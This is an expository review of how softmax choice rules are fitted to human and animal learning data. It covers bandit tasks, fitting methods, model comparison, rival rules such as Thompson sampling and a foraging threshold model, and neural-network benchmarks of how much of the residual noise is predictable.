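# Softmax choice rules fitted to human and animal learning data

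## What is softmax, and how is it fitted to choices?

The softmax choice rule converts the values that a person or animal places on the available options into the probability of choosing each one. Options with higher values are more likely to be chosen, but the others keep some chance. Cognitive scientists use the rule mostly to study learning by trial and error, where they combine it with a learning rule that updates the values after every outcome. The combined model has two unknowns: the learning rate, α, which sets how fast the values change, and the inverse temperature, β, which sets how closely choices follow them. Researchers estimate both from a participant's recorded choices, and many then compare the estimates across ages, drugs and psychiatric diagnoses, assuming that β reflects something about the person. How much β reflects the person depends on details of the model and the fitting.

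### A bandit task, trial by trial

The standard experiment is the bandit task, named after "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, base their examples on a version with two machines and 1,000 trials. One machine gives a point on 80% of plays and the other on 20%. The participant does not know these rates and has to learn about them by picking a machine, seeing whether it gives a point, and picking again. In a "restless" bandit the rates drift as she plays, and in a reversal learning task the good and bad machines swap rates without warning.

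The learning rule keeps one running value, Q, for each machine. After a play that brings reward r, the value of the machine just played changes to

Q(new) = Q + α(r − Q)

The bracket is the prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected, and α is the fraction of that error by which the value Q moves. If α is 0, Q never changes, and if α is 1, Q becomes the latest reward and earlier rewards have no effect. In between, Q is a weighted average of past rewards in which each one counts 1 − α times as much as the reward after it. Psychologists call this the delta rule, or the Rescorla–Wagner rule after the two psychologists who published it in 1972 as a theory of conditioning.

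Values alone do not settle what the participant will do. Suppose she always took the higher one. If both values started at zero and the poor machine happened to pay first, its value would stay above zero for ever (each disappointment only shrinks it by a fraction), and she would never once try the good machine. Real participants do switch, and the softmax rule allows for it. The probability of choosing option k is

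P(k) = exp(βQ(k)) / Σ exp(βQ(i))

where the sum runs over all the options on offer. The exponential gives every option a positive weight, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. When β is zero all the weights are equal and choice is random. As β grows, the best option takes a larger and larger share, until in the limit it takes everything.

With two machines, A and B, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(βQ(A)) leaves

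P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[Q(A) − Q(B)]))

so the only quantity that matters is β times the difference in value. Adding ten points to both values changes nothing. Nor does doubling both values while halving β, which is why a β has no meaning apart from the scale of the rewards. For a feel of the numbers, take a participant who has learned the true payout rates of 0.8 and 0.2. The difference is 0.6, and she chooses the better machine 65% of the time if her β is 1, 86% if it is 3, 95% if it is 5 and 99.8% if it is 10.

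Now three trials in full, with α = 0.3, β = 3 and both values starting at zero.

| Trial | Q(A), Q(B) before | Choice | Probability of that choice | Reward | Prediction error | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | A | 0.50 | 1 | +1.00 | Q(A) = 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30, 0 | A | 0.71 | 0 | −0.30 | Q(A) = 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.21, 0 | B | 0.35 | 1 | +1.00 | Q(B) = 0.30 |

### From choices to parameters

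The product of the three probabilities, 0.124, is the likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to this exact sequence of choices, given the rewards received. Choosing at random on every trial gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125, so the model with α = 0.3 and β = 3 fits these choices very slightly worse than chance. This is because of trial 3, where the model gave A the higher probability but the participant chose B. The result also depends on the starting values. If both values start at 0.5 instead of zero, as in one of Wilson and Collins's examples, the same parameters give a likelihood of 0.163, well above 0.125.

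Maximum likelihood fitting repeats this calculation for different values of α and β and keeps the pair that makes the observed choices most probable. With α held at 0.3, the best β for the three trials is about 1.4, and the likelihood rises to 0.129. With both parameters free, the search arrives at implausible estimates, an α of 1 and an infinite β. A participant with these parameters would value each option by its last payout alone and always choose the one with the higher value. She would be certain to repeat A after its win, but indifferent after A's loss made its value equal to B's again. The likelihood is therefore 0.5 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.25. That is twice the likelihood under choosing by coin flip, but three choices are too few to make the estimates believable.

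Real data sets have hundreds of trials, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With that many trials, fitting programs add up the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves, because a thousand probabilities of one half multiply to about 10⁻³⁰¹, close to the smallest number a computer normally stores. Each probability depends on the participant's actual choices and winnings on earlier trials, even if the model would have chosen differently.

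The search can also get stuck. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* that fitting models of this family is not a convex problem, so a program that improves one starting guess step by step is not guaranteed to find the best fit. (In their version, the values of unplayed machines decay, and a reward sensitivity ρ, which multiplies the rewards before learning, replaces β.) The usual remedy is to start from many random guesses and keep the best result. Zhu and colleagues instead let the weights on past rewards shrink with age in any pattern, rather than by a constant factor as in the delta rule. This looser problem is convex, and in their tests solving it gave about as good a fit in much less time.

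Maximum a posteriori (MAP) fitting deals with the runaway β more directly. The researcher states in advance how plausible different parameter values are (the prior), and the computer maximises the likelihood multiplied by that plausibility. A prior that makes enormous values of β improbable would bring the three-trial estimate back to a sensible value. But the estimate then depends partly on the prior, and Wilson and Collins warn that a bad prior causes problems of its own.

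In hierarchical Bayesian fitting, the prior for each person comes from the group. The program estimates everyone's parameters together with the group's average and spread. Each person's estimate moves towards the group average, and it moves further when her choices provide less information. It moves a lot for someone with 30 erratic trials and hardly at all for someone with 1,000 orderly ones. A full Bayesian analysis returns a range of credible values for each parameter, but many studies use a shortcut that returns a single value. They fit each person under the current group distribution, re-estimate the distribution from those fits and their uncertainty, and repeat until the results stop changing much.

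Researchers can compare the three methods by parameter recovery. They simulate data from known parameters, fit the model to those data, and check whether the estimates match the known values. Suthaharan, Corlett and Ang (2021), in *Computational modeling of behavioral tasks*, did this for 100 simulated people with 200 trials each. For β (on a logarithmic scale), the correlation between true and recovered values was 0.79 under maximum likelihood, 0.85 under MAP and 0.92 under the hierarchical shortcut. For α, also on a transformed scale, the correlations were 0.83, 0.87 and 0.92. The ranking makes sense, but the test favored the hierarchical shortcut because the simulated people's parameters came from the kind of bell curve it assumes.

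Recovery also depends on the value of β. Wilson and Collins ran 1,000 simulated participants through their two-machine task and recovered β well when it was between 1 and 10, but less well outside that range, where they also recovered α poorly. The percentages above explain the upper limit. A participant with a β of 10 already picks the better machine 99.8% of the time once she has learned the payout rates, so raising β to 20 barely changes her choices. Wilson and Collins point out that this is a best case because the data came from the model itself, which is never true of a person's data.

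### Judging a fit

A model with more parameters nearly always reaches a higher likelihood, even if the extra parameters only fit noise. The two common fit scores therefore include a penalty for each parameter. With L for the highest likelihood, k for the number of parameters and T for the number of trials, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) is 2k − 2 ln L, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is k ln T − 2 ln L. Lower is better for both. With 1,000 trials, each parameter adds a penalty of 2 to the AIC and 6.9 to the BIC, so the BIC favours simpler models more strongly. The number of parameters is only a rough measure of flexibility and can mislead when the models differ in form, as COSMOS Konstanz's online teaching notes, *tutorial 3 model comparisons*, point out. Noisy choices also make models harder to compare. Wilson and Collins simulated a four-parameter model that included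 a tendency to repeat past choices. When they allowed β to be small, which makes choices noisier, the right model had the lowest BIC only 30% of the time.

AIC and BIC rank models against one another but don't show whether any of them fits well. To measure fit on the scale of a single choice, many papers report the average likelihood per trial, which is the T-th root of the likelihood over T trials. The three trials above give 0.498, compared with 0.5 for guessing at random between two options. A perfect prediction would score 1, but if people's choices are partly random, no model can reach that score, and the highest achievable score is unknown.

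A model can even score better on a learner it describes wrongly than on one it describes correctly. Wilson and Collins show this with two artificial learners on a task in which a picture indicates which of three buttons will give a reward. One learner ignores the pictures and chooses with little noise, while the other uses them and chooses noisily. A model that uses the pictures predicted the first learner's choices better than the second's, because low noise made the first learner easier to predict.

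A simulation check catches mistakes of this kind. The researcher runs the fitted model on the task from the beginning, lets it make its own choices, and compares its behaviour with the participant's. In the example just given, the model fitted to the learner that ignored the pictures learned far better than that learner had. Wilson and Collins take a second case from Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin, who simulated a learner on a reversal task and fitted two simple models to its choices. A model that only repeats earlier choices scored better than one that stays after a win and shifts after a loss. But the repeating model does not use reward, so when it runs by itself it cannot follow a reversal, which is the main thing the task tests.

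These checks don't show whether a person's β is stable from one session to the next. Researchers usually measure that with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in a set of measurements that comes from lasting differences between people. The ICC is close to 1 if people differ from each other but each gets nearly the same β on two tests, and close to 0 if a person's second β is no closer to her own first one than to someone else's. One common version, for absolute agreement, also falls when the whole group's β shifts between sessions, which an ordinary correlation would miss. The ICC depends on the fitting method as well as on the people. In *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts*, a study of a reversal learning task, hierarchical estimates were far more reliable than maximum likelihood ones.

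### Where the rule came from

The softmax formula predates its use in learning experiments. In 1959 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce proposed his choice axiom, which implies that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever other options are available. It follows that each option has a fixed positive weight and that people choose it with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. Softmax is the case where the weight is exp(βQ). *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) traces the formula from Luce to the economist Daniel McFadden, who in 1974 made it a standard tool for studying consumer choice. In this setting, a person's choices follow softmax exactly if a random disturbance from the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like shape, is added to each option's value and she takes the option with the highest total.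 β is then large when the disturbances are small.

Computer scientists used softmax because a program that learns by trial and error has to keep trying options that look inferior, or it will miss the ones it has underrated. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, gave such programs a way to learn values, and softmax was one convenient way to turn those values into varied actions. The word "temperature" comes from physics, where the same expression, the Boltzmann distribution, describes how particles spread over energy levels as they heat up. Psychologists and neuroscientists then adopted Q-learning with softmax as a theory of how people and animals behave, and Nathaniel Daw's 2011 tutorial chapter, *Trial-by-trial data analysis using computational models*, described how to fit such models to data.

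Engineers choose β, but psychologists have to estimate it and then interpret it, and their interpretations differ even when they use the same equation. For Suthaharan and colleagues, a low β means that someone is still exploring the other options. Wilson and Collins allow that the low-value choices may be either exploration or mistakes. Xu and Ji (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model*, apply the rule to logs of puzzles and educational games and interpret β as the player's ability. The formula alone can't show which interpretation is right, because β absorbs whatever variability the fitted values leave unexplained.

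### The same formula in preference learning

Algorithms that infer people's values from their choices need a model of how values lead to choices. The usual model is softmax, known in this field as Boltzmann rationality, which *Human irrationality* (2021) describes as "the most popular stochastic model used in reward inference". In inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from observed behaviour, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ*), where Q* is the value a person would assign to the action if she already knew the task and planned perfectly (*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, 2024). In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train language models on people's judgements, annotators compare two outputs, and the probability of preferring the first is the two-option softmax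 above with rewards in place of learned values. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that developers typically use the same β for all annotators and comparisons. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the common version sets β to 1, and estimating it instead requires calibration on some choices for which the rewards are already known.

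One argument for this assumption is mathematical. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) contains a proof that, among all the ways of choosing that reach a given satisfactory level of expected reward, the Boltzmann rule requires the fewest further assumptions. This is a reason to use the rule when we don't know how people choose. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also cites the rule's record in explaining bets, attention to adverts and decisions in the brain, an argument that is only as strong as that record. Setting β wrongly can distort the inferred rewards, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that setting it too high is particularly harmful.

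*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality is not a model of learning and has to be combined with an assumption about how the person's estimates improve. The participant in the three-trial example chose A, A and B. An algorithm that assumes her values were fixed from the start would conclude that she mildly prefers A. The delta rule, which uses the reward from each choice, ends with a higher value for B (0.30) than for A (0.21).

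## Which choice rule best predicts choices in bandit tasks?

In bandit tasks, softmax has mostly predicted choices better than rules that ignore how far apart the learned values are. But it tends to predict them less well than versions of softmax that also include the participant's uncertainty, and in 2026 a rule that hardly compares the options predicted choices better than standard softmax in five experiments. Which rule predicts best affects what β means, because each rule treats a different part of behaviour as noise.

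### The rival rules

Take a participant who has learned that one option, or arm, is worth 0.6 and the other 0.4. Call them A and B. Under softmax with a β of 5, she chooses A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × 0.2)) = 0.73

Probability matching makes the chance of choosing an option equal to its share of the total value:

P(k) = Q(k) / Σ Q(i)

Matching chooses each option in proportion to its value, so if options A and B have values of 0.6 and 0.4, it chooses A with probability 0.60. If those values are payout probabilities, a matcher wins on 52% of trials but would win on 60% by always choosing A. People seem to match anyway, and *Pallidal neuromodulation of the explore/exploit trade-off in decision-making* links matching to people's many choices of the worse option, even in fairly easy reversal tasks. Since Q equals exp(ln Q), matching is softmax with a β of 1 applied to the logarithms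 of the values, so its choice probabilities depend on the ratios between values instead of the differences.

An ε-greedy participant takes the best option on most trials, but on a fraction ε of them she picks at random from all K options:

P(best) = 1 − ε + ε/K, and P(any other) = ε/K

With ε = 0.2 and two arms, she chooses A with probability 0.90.

The other two rules need to know how sure she is of each value. The delta rule keeps no record of this, so researchers usually replace it with the Kalman filter, which stores an estimate Q and a standard deviation S for each arm. After a reward, Q moves by a fraction κ of the prediction error, where

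κ = S² / (S² + σ²)

and σ² is the variance of single rewards around the arm's true mean. So κ does the work of α, but it changes from trial to trial. If S starts at 10 and σ² is 10, κ is 0.91 for the first reward from an arm and 0.48 for the second, because the first reward has already cut S to about 3. In a restless task, S grows again while the participant leaves the arm alone.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, draws one random value for each arm from a bell curve with mean Q and standard deviation S, and takes the arm with the highest draw. The participant therefore chooses each arm with the probability that, as far as she knows, it is the best one. For two arms,

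P(A) = Φ([Q(A) − Q(B)] / √(S(A)² + S(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.92 if both standard deviations are 0.1, and 0.68 if both are 0.3. The rule has no temperature. Its randomness comes from ignorance and fades as the participant learns.

The last rule is softmax with an uncertainty bonus:

P(k) = exp(β[Q(k) + φS(k)]) / Σ exp(β[Q(i) + φS(i)])

The parameter φ sets how much she values a unit of uncertainty. If both arms are equally uncertain, the bonus cancels and ordinary softmax remains. Suppose instead that S is 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B, and φ is 1. Each arm's value plus its bonus is then 0.7, so she is indifferent, whereas Thompson sampling with the same uncertainties still chooses A with probability 0.74. Researchers treat a positive φ as the sign of directed exploration, which means choosing an option because more would be learned from it. The variability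 in softmax, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling is random exploration.

### What data would tell them apart

Telling the rules apart requires more than one pair of values, because a softmax with a β of about 2 gives 0.60 for the pair above, as matching does. These probabilities of choosing the better arm show how the rules differ across several pairs.

| Rule | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
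|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 5 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Probability matching | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Thompson sampling, both S = 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | above 0.99 |
| Thompson sampling, both S = 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Softmax with bonus, β = 5, φ = 1, S = 0.1 for the better arm and 0.3 for the worse | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Experimenters can distinguish between choice rules by changing the values of the arms. In a two-armed task, raising both values by the same amount changes the choice probabilities predicted by the matching rule only. Widening the gap between the values changes the predictions of every rule except ε-greedy. Adding a third arm also helps, because a softmax participant who doesn't choose the best arm usually chooses the second best, while an ε-greedy participant is as likely to choose the worst.

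Softmax and the two rules based on uncertainty are harder to separate, because participants in an ordinary bandit task play the good arms more and so remain more uncertain about the poor ones. Choosing a poor arm to learn about it then looks much like choosing it by mistake. According to *Human Belief State-Based Exploration and Exploitation*, studies of static two-armed bandits find exploration that depends on uncertainty once they control for this confound between value and uncertainty.

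### Four arms with drifting payoffs

*Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans* (Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2006) introduced the task that most later comparisons use. Participants made 300 choices among four slot machines whose average payoffs drifted independently. Softmax fitted the choices better than ε-greedy did, so the participants' errors depended on the machines' values. Adding an uncertainty bonus to softmax did not improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameter.

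The learning rule may have hidden the uncertainty bonus. In the fitted model, participants overestimated how quickly the payoffs drifted, almost as if only an arm's latest payoff counted. Such a learner soon becomes about equally unsure of every arm she isn't playing, so the bonus would be about the same for each of them.

Speekenbrink and Konstantinidis (2015) also used a restless bandit but tested a wider set of models. They found that a substantial number of participants chose according to the probability that each option offered the highest reward, as Thompson sampling does. Daw and colleagues did not include that rule among the three they tested, so the two results don't strictly conflict.

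*Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* (Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of this kind. It used data from 31 young men in the placebo condition of *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making*. Each man made 300 choices among four arms with drifting payoffs, and the group picked the highest-paying arm on about 68% of trials. Tuzsus and colleagues fitted 21 models, combining the delta rule with nine choice rules and the Kalman filter with twelve. They ranked the models by WAIC, a score for Bayesian fits that, like the AIC, penalises flexibility. The best-ranked model combined the Kalman filter with an uncertainty bonus and a tendency to repeat earlier choices. The bonus was reliably positive across the group, with a median φ of 1.32.

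The winning model did reasonably well in absolute terms. Its simulated choices matched the real ones on 67% of trials for the median participant, compared with 25% for guessing, but agreement ranged from 39% to 90% across the men. The model also switched arms somewhat more often than they did. All 21 models used softmax, so the comparison could identify useful additions to softmax but could not show whether ε-greedy or Thompson sampling was better.

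Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, re-estimated the parameters for the same 31 men as a human baseline. They also used the Kalman filter, but with hierarchical Bayesian fitting. Without a term for repeating the last choice, the average uncertainty bonus, φ, was 0.16 (standard deviation 0.15), which is hard to distinguish from zero. With the term, it was 0.88 (standard deviation 0.17). Repeating a choice and trying an uncertain arm are opposing tendencies, so a model that leaves out repetition can miss the uncertainty bonus, which is another possible reason for the missing bonus in 2006.

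The average β rose only slightly, from 0.161 under plain softmax to 0.168 under either extension. These values are small only because the payoffs were around 50 points. With a β of 0.168, a ten-point advantage gives odds of about 5 to 1 in a choice between two arms. A φ of 0.88 means that one point of standard deviation was worth 0.88 points of expected payoff.

Tuzsus and colleagues analysed the same 31 people as Zhang and colleagues, so the agreement between the two papers is weak evidence. A nonzero φ also needs careful interpretation, because it can come from fitting the wrong rule. Zhang and colleagues fitted the softmax model with the bonus to artificial ε-greedy players, whose choices don't depend on uncertainty. As ε rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the fitted β fell from 0.111 to 0.012, as it should, but φ rose from −4.5 to 27.

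People may also differ in how they respond to uncertainty. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2012), in *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More*, describe the evidence that uncertainty drives exploration as mixed, and propose that a motive to learn about the unknown competes with a motive to avoid it as possibly dangerous. In the data of Tuzsus and colleagues, individual values of φ ranged from −2.01 to 5.40, so at least one of the men seems to have avoided uncertain arms. Seeking out uncertain arms wasn't essential for earning points, since neural networks trained on the task did about as well without it.

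### Two arms with fixed payoffs

With fixed payoffs the case for uncertainty is stronger. Gershman (2018) had 45 people play 20 short games online, each with ten choices between two new arms. The arms' true means came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and single rewards varied around them with a variance of 10, so one or two tries told a participant a lot. He described the choices with a hybrid rule:

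P(A) = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU)

V is the difference in estimated value, Q(A) − Q(B). RU is relative uncertainty, S(A) − S(B), and TU is total uncertainty, √(S(A)² + S(B)²). The first term acts much like softmax, with w₁ in the role of β. The second adds a bonus for the less familiar arm. The third makes choices more random when the participant knows little about either arm. If w₃ is 1 and the other weights are zero, the formula is Thompson sampling. Gershman concluded that people use both directed exploration and random exploration that increases with total uncertainty.

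Zhang and colleagues refitted these data and scored each rule on how well it predicted the choices of people left out of the fitting. The score is the average log probability per choice, and the last column converts it to an average likelihood.

| Rule | Log score per choice | As a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | −0.393 | 0.675 |
| Softmax with uncertainty bonus | −0.346 | 0.708 |
| The same, with a term for repeating the last choice | −0.335 | 0.715 |
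| Gershman's hybrid | −0.329 | 0.720 |

The bonus brings most of the improvement, raising the log-likelihood by about 420 units over the 9,000 choices in the data set. The hybrid ranks first without a term for repetition, but its lead over the third rule is small by comparison and Zhang and colleagues give no standard errors, so the order of those two is uncertain.

The average β also changes, rising from 0.31 under plain softmax to 0.46 with the bonus. The plain softmax estimate is about a third lower because that rule treats visits to the less familiar arm as noise. A researcher who fitted only plain softmax here would conclude that value influenced people's choices less than the better-fitting model implies.

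*Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* provides a cleaner test because it set the uncertainty by design. In it, 31 people chose between two arms, each labelled safe or risky. A safe arm gave the same reward throughout a block, while a risky arm's reward varied around a fixed mean. When one arm is safe and the other risky, swapping the labels reverses the relative uncertainty without changing the total, so under the hybrid rule people should lean towards whichever arm is risky. Relative uncertainty is zero when both arms are risky or both are safe, but total uncertainty is higher with two risky arms, so choices should then follow the value difference less closely. The participants showed both effects, with relative uncertainty guiding directed exploration and total uncertainty guiding random exploration.

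Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) also separated the two kinds of exploration, using the horizon task. In each game, the experimenter dictates the first four choices, which show the participant either two payoffs from each arm or one from one arm and three from the other. The participant then makes either one free choice or six. Because the experimenter controls the first four choices, the less familiar arm isn't usually the worse one, as it is when participants choose freely from the start. Information from a free choice is useful only if more choices follow, so the key comparison is between the first free choices in short and long games.

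In the long games, people chose the less familiar arm more often (directed exploration). When they had seen both arms equally often, they also chose the arm with the lower average more often (random exploration). Softmax with a fixed β predicts neither change, because the learned values are the same however many choices are left. β has to be lower in long games to describe the second change. At least part of β therefore reflects how useful exploring is at the time, and the same person can have two values of β within an hour. Tuzsus and colleagues note one limitation of the design, which is that exploration can unfold over at most six free choices, compared with 300 in a restless bandit.

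### A rule that ignores the other arm

All the rules so far compare the options with each other. Biologists who study foraging usually make a simpler assumption: an animal stays with its current food source until the yield drops below a threshold, then leaves. *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* (Zid, Laurie and colleagues, 2026) builds a learning model on this idea. The model uses the delta rule to track only the value of staying with the current option, and compares that value with a fixed threshold. If the participant leaves, she picks one of the other options at random. The comparison is noisy and has its own β, so with two arms the model resembles softmax with a constant in place of the other arm's value.

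In the first experiment, people recruited online each made 300 choices between two decks of cards whose odds of winning drifted. For the 254 people in the model comparison, the AIC was 47,675 for the threshold model and 49,840 for the delta rule with softmax. Over 76,200 choices, this difference leaves little doubt that the threshold model fits the group better, but the gain per choice is small. The average likelihood is 0.739 for the threshold model and 0.726 for the delta rule with softmax.

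The pattern of switching better distinguishes the two models. Softmax predicts the most switching when the two decks are about equally good, even if both are excellent, while the threshold model predicts the most when the decks are poor. People switched less when both decks were paying well, as the threshold model predicts. Zid and colleagues also tested, person by person, whether the value of the unchosen deck affected the decision to stay. Only 11 of 254 people showed a significant effect in the direction expected if they were comparing the decks. A test on one person's 300 choices will miss weak effects, but the same test detected an effect of the chosen deck's value in 118 people. Ignoring the other deck was not a better strategy for the task, since in simulations the softmax learner chose the better deck more often.

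The threshold model also fitted the group data better in four further experiments. In one, the two payout rates always added up to one, so results from one deck also gave information about the other. Another had three arms and faster drift. In groups of 50, the model's lead in AIC grew from 347 with two arms to 455 with three and 492 with four. In the smallest experiment, with 29 people in a laboratory, Zid and colleagues found no significant difference when they compared the fits person by person.

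Under softmax, people who leave one arm of a three-armed bandit should favour the better of the other two. At most 8% of participants did so. About one in six favoured one of the two, often the worse one, and the threshold model with its random departures doesn't explain that either.

How much of this counts against softmax depends on the learning rule. The standard delta rule leaves an arm's value unchanged while the participant chooses other arms. When Zid and colleagues let that value decay instead, the AIC of the softmax model dropped from 49,840 to 47,887, which closes about nine tenths of the gap with the threshold model. This makes sense because a decaying value ends up close to a constant, which is what the threshold model uses. Most of the original difference therefore came from the models' assumptions about memory for the unchosen arm rather than from the choice rule. Still, for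 every model they extended, the threshold version fitted the group better than the softmax version.

The ranking can also depend on the fit score. One softmax model had a better AIC than the basic threshold model, 47,351 against 47,675. It had two extra parameters for the influence of past choices, which made four per person against three. For a person with 300 trials, the penalty per parameter is 5.7 under BIC and 2 under AIC. The threshold model is ahead by about 620 on BIC, recalculated from the log-likelihoods that Zid and colleagues report. When they gave the threshold model the same two extra parameters, it had the better AIC as well, but the median person's scores were practically tied, at 168.64 against 168.85.

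### Matching in monkeys, and mice that like a gamble

Comparisons in animals often involve "matching", which can mean two things. Under probability matching, the rule above, an option's share of choices equals its share of the payout probabilities. Under the matching law, which Richard Herrnstein described in pigeons in 1961, an option's share of choices equals its share of the rewards the animal has earned.

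The two disagree in an ordinary bandit task. Let the payout rates be 0.6 and 0.4, and let c be the share of choices that go to A. A yields 0.6c rewards per trial and B yields 0.4(1 − c), so the matching law requires

c = 0.6c / (0.6c + 0.4(1 − c))

The only solutions are c = 1 and c = 0, which means choosing one arm exclusively. An animal that matched probabilities would choose A 60% of the time and earn 69% of its rewards there, which violates the law. Mixed choices can satisfy the law when the experimenter baits the options, so that a reward, once set up, stays until the animal collects it. An option then becomes more likely to hold a reward the longer the animal has gone without choosing it, so occasional visits to the poorer one make sense.

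Experiments with monkeys have mostly used baited options. Sugrue, Corrado and Newsome (2004) had monkeys choose between two coloured targets with eye movements, and predicted each choice from the colours' shares of recent rewards, which applies the matching law moment by moment. Corrado, Sugrue, Seung and Newsome (2005) reanalysed the same data and found that the difference between the two colours' recent rewards, passed through an S-shaped curve, predicted choices better than the shares did. Two-option softmax is one such curve, so animals whose overall behaviour follows the matching law may still make each choice by a rule like softmax. However, these data came from only two monkeys, and Lau and Glimcher (2005), who also studied two, found that predicting choices well required the animals' past choices as well as their rewards.

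Work on mice suggests adding a term for uncertainty to the choice rule. In *Chronic nicotine increases midbrain dopamine neuron activity*, mice moved between three marked places in a round arena and were rewarded with electrical stimulation of a reward pathway in the brain. The places paid out on 100%, 50% and 25% of visits. No place paid out twice in a row, so the mouse always had to choose between the other two. Its choices depended on the payout probability, the uncertainty and the effort of moving. Naudé and colleagues (2016) had modelled the choices of mice in a similar task and found that uncertainty itself motivated normal mice.

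The uncertainty in that analysis, unlike S in the Kalman filter, is the unpredictability of a single payoff, p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the place that pays half the time, 0.19 for the 25% place and zero for the place that always pays. Practice doesn't reduce it. A mouse that has learned all three rates has little more to find out at the 50% place, so its visits there may reflect a taste for gambling rather than directed exploration, though the same kind of bonus in the softmax formula would describe both.

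## How much of the fitted noise is really predictable behaviour?

A softmax model can fit better than competing models and still miss a lot of predictable behaviour. A low β can mean that a person chooses erratically or that she follows a pattern the researcher didn't model. Neural networks can be used to tell the two apart because they assume very little about how people choose. In the largest human data set, a network removed about a quarter of the uncertainty left by a good softmax model. In animals, the reduction is probably a few per cent.

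### Why a missing process looks like noise

Suppose a participant has a β of 5 and has learned values that differ by 0.4. β times the difference is 2, so she chooses the better arm 88% of the time. Now suppose a second influence, unrelated to value, raises the 2 to 4 on half the trials and lowers it to 0 on the other half. She then chooses the better arm on 98% of the trials where it is raised and 50% of those where it is lowered, or 74% overall. A researcher who doesn't know about the second influence would use the 74% to estimate β at 2.6. The participant is as sensitive to value as before, but averaging over the second influence has flattened the curve.

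The estimate of β drops because the pushes are unrelated to value. Missing processes tend to have this effect, but one that mostly favours the better arm can raise β instead. A habit of repeating choices may do this, since a participant who has learned the task mostly repeats good choices, and some of the habit's effect is then counted as an effect of value. *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation* (2016) describes adding a random term for unexplained variance as standard, but this practice leaves open how much of that variance is random.

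### How well networks predict choices

In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) collected 617,871 choices from 862 people, who played blocks of 150 trials with four arms and drifting payoffs of 1 to 100 points. They compared 48 variants of a model that combines the delta rule with softmax. The best variant had six parameters, including one for forgetting and one for repeating the last choice.

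They also trained a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal memory from trial to trial and has many adjustable weights instead of a few meaningful parameters. They built hybrids between the two, which kept part of the softmax model's structure and used small networks for the rest. They fitted every model to data from 80% of the participants and tested its predictions on other people, so extra flexibility helped only if it captured patterns that those people shared.

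| Model | Average likelihood per choice |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Best softmax model | 60.6% |
| Same structure, with networks as update rules | 60.8% |
| The same, with access to the other arms' values | 65.4% |
| The same, with a memory of past rewards and past choices | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted network | 68.3% |

Eckstein and colleagues call these figures the percentage of choices predicted correctly, but calculate them from the likelihood, so the figures are the average likelihood per choice described earlier. The gap between the best softmax model and the network is 7.7 points. Log likelihoods add up across choices, and on that scale the average loss is about 0.50 for the softmax model and about 0.38 for the network, which is 24% lower. The plain model with only α and β did worse than the six-parameter one.

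Some of the gap may come from differences between people. The softmax model used one set of parameters for everybody, while a network can adapt its predictions to each person based on their early choices. Eckstein and colleagues report that these differences don't account for their main results, but accept that they may contribute.

In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by fitting parameters to each subject separately. Their system has a language model repeatedly edit short programs and keeps those that predict choices best. They applied it to the same four-armed human task and to four sets of animal data, comparing the programs with a strong handcrafted model for each dataset. The table shows the programs' leads over these models in percentage points of average likelihood.

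| Data | Best programs' lead over the handcrafted model | Network's lead, by subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| People, four arms | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Rats, bandit task | 0.50 | similar |
| Rats, two-step task | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Flies, bandit task | 0.51 | 0.4 |
| Monkeys, bandit task | 0.47 | −0.5 |

In the monkey data the network did worse than the handcrafted model, probably because there was too little data to train it. If the handcrafted models score between 65% and 80%, a half-point lead removes only 2 to 3% of the remaining log loss. So in the animal bandit tasks, the best available predictors also fail to predict most of the behaviour that is fitted as noise in the handcrafted models.

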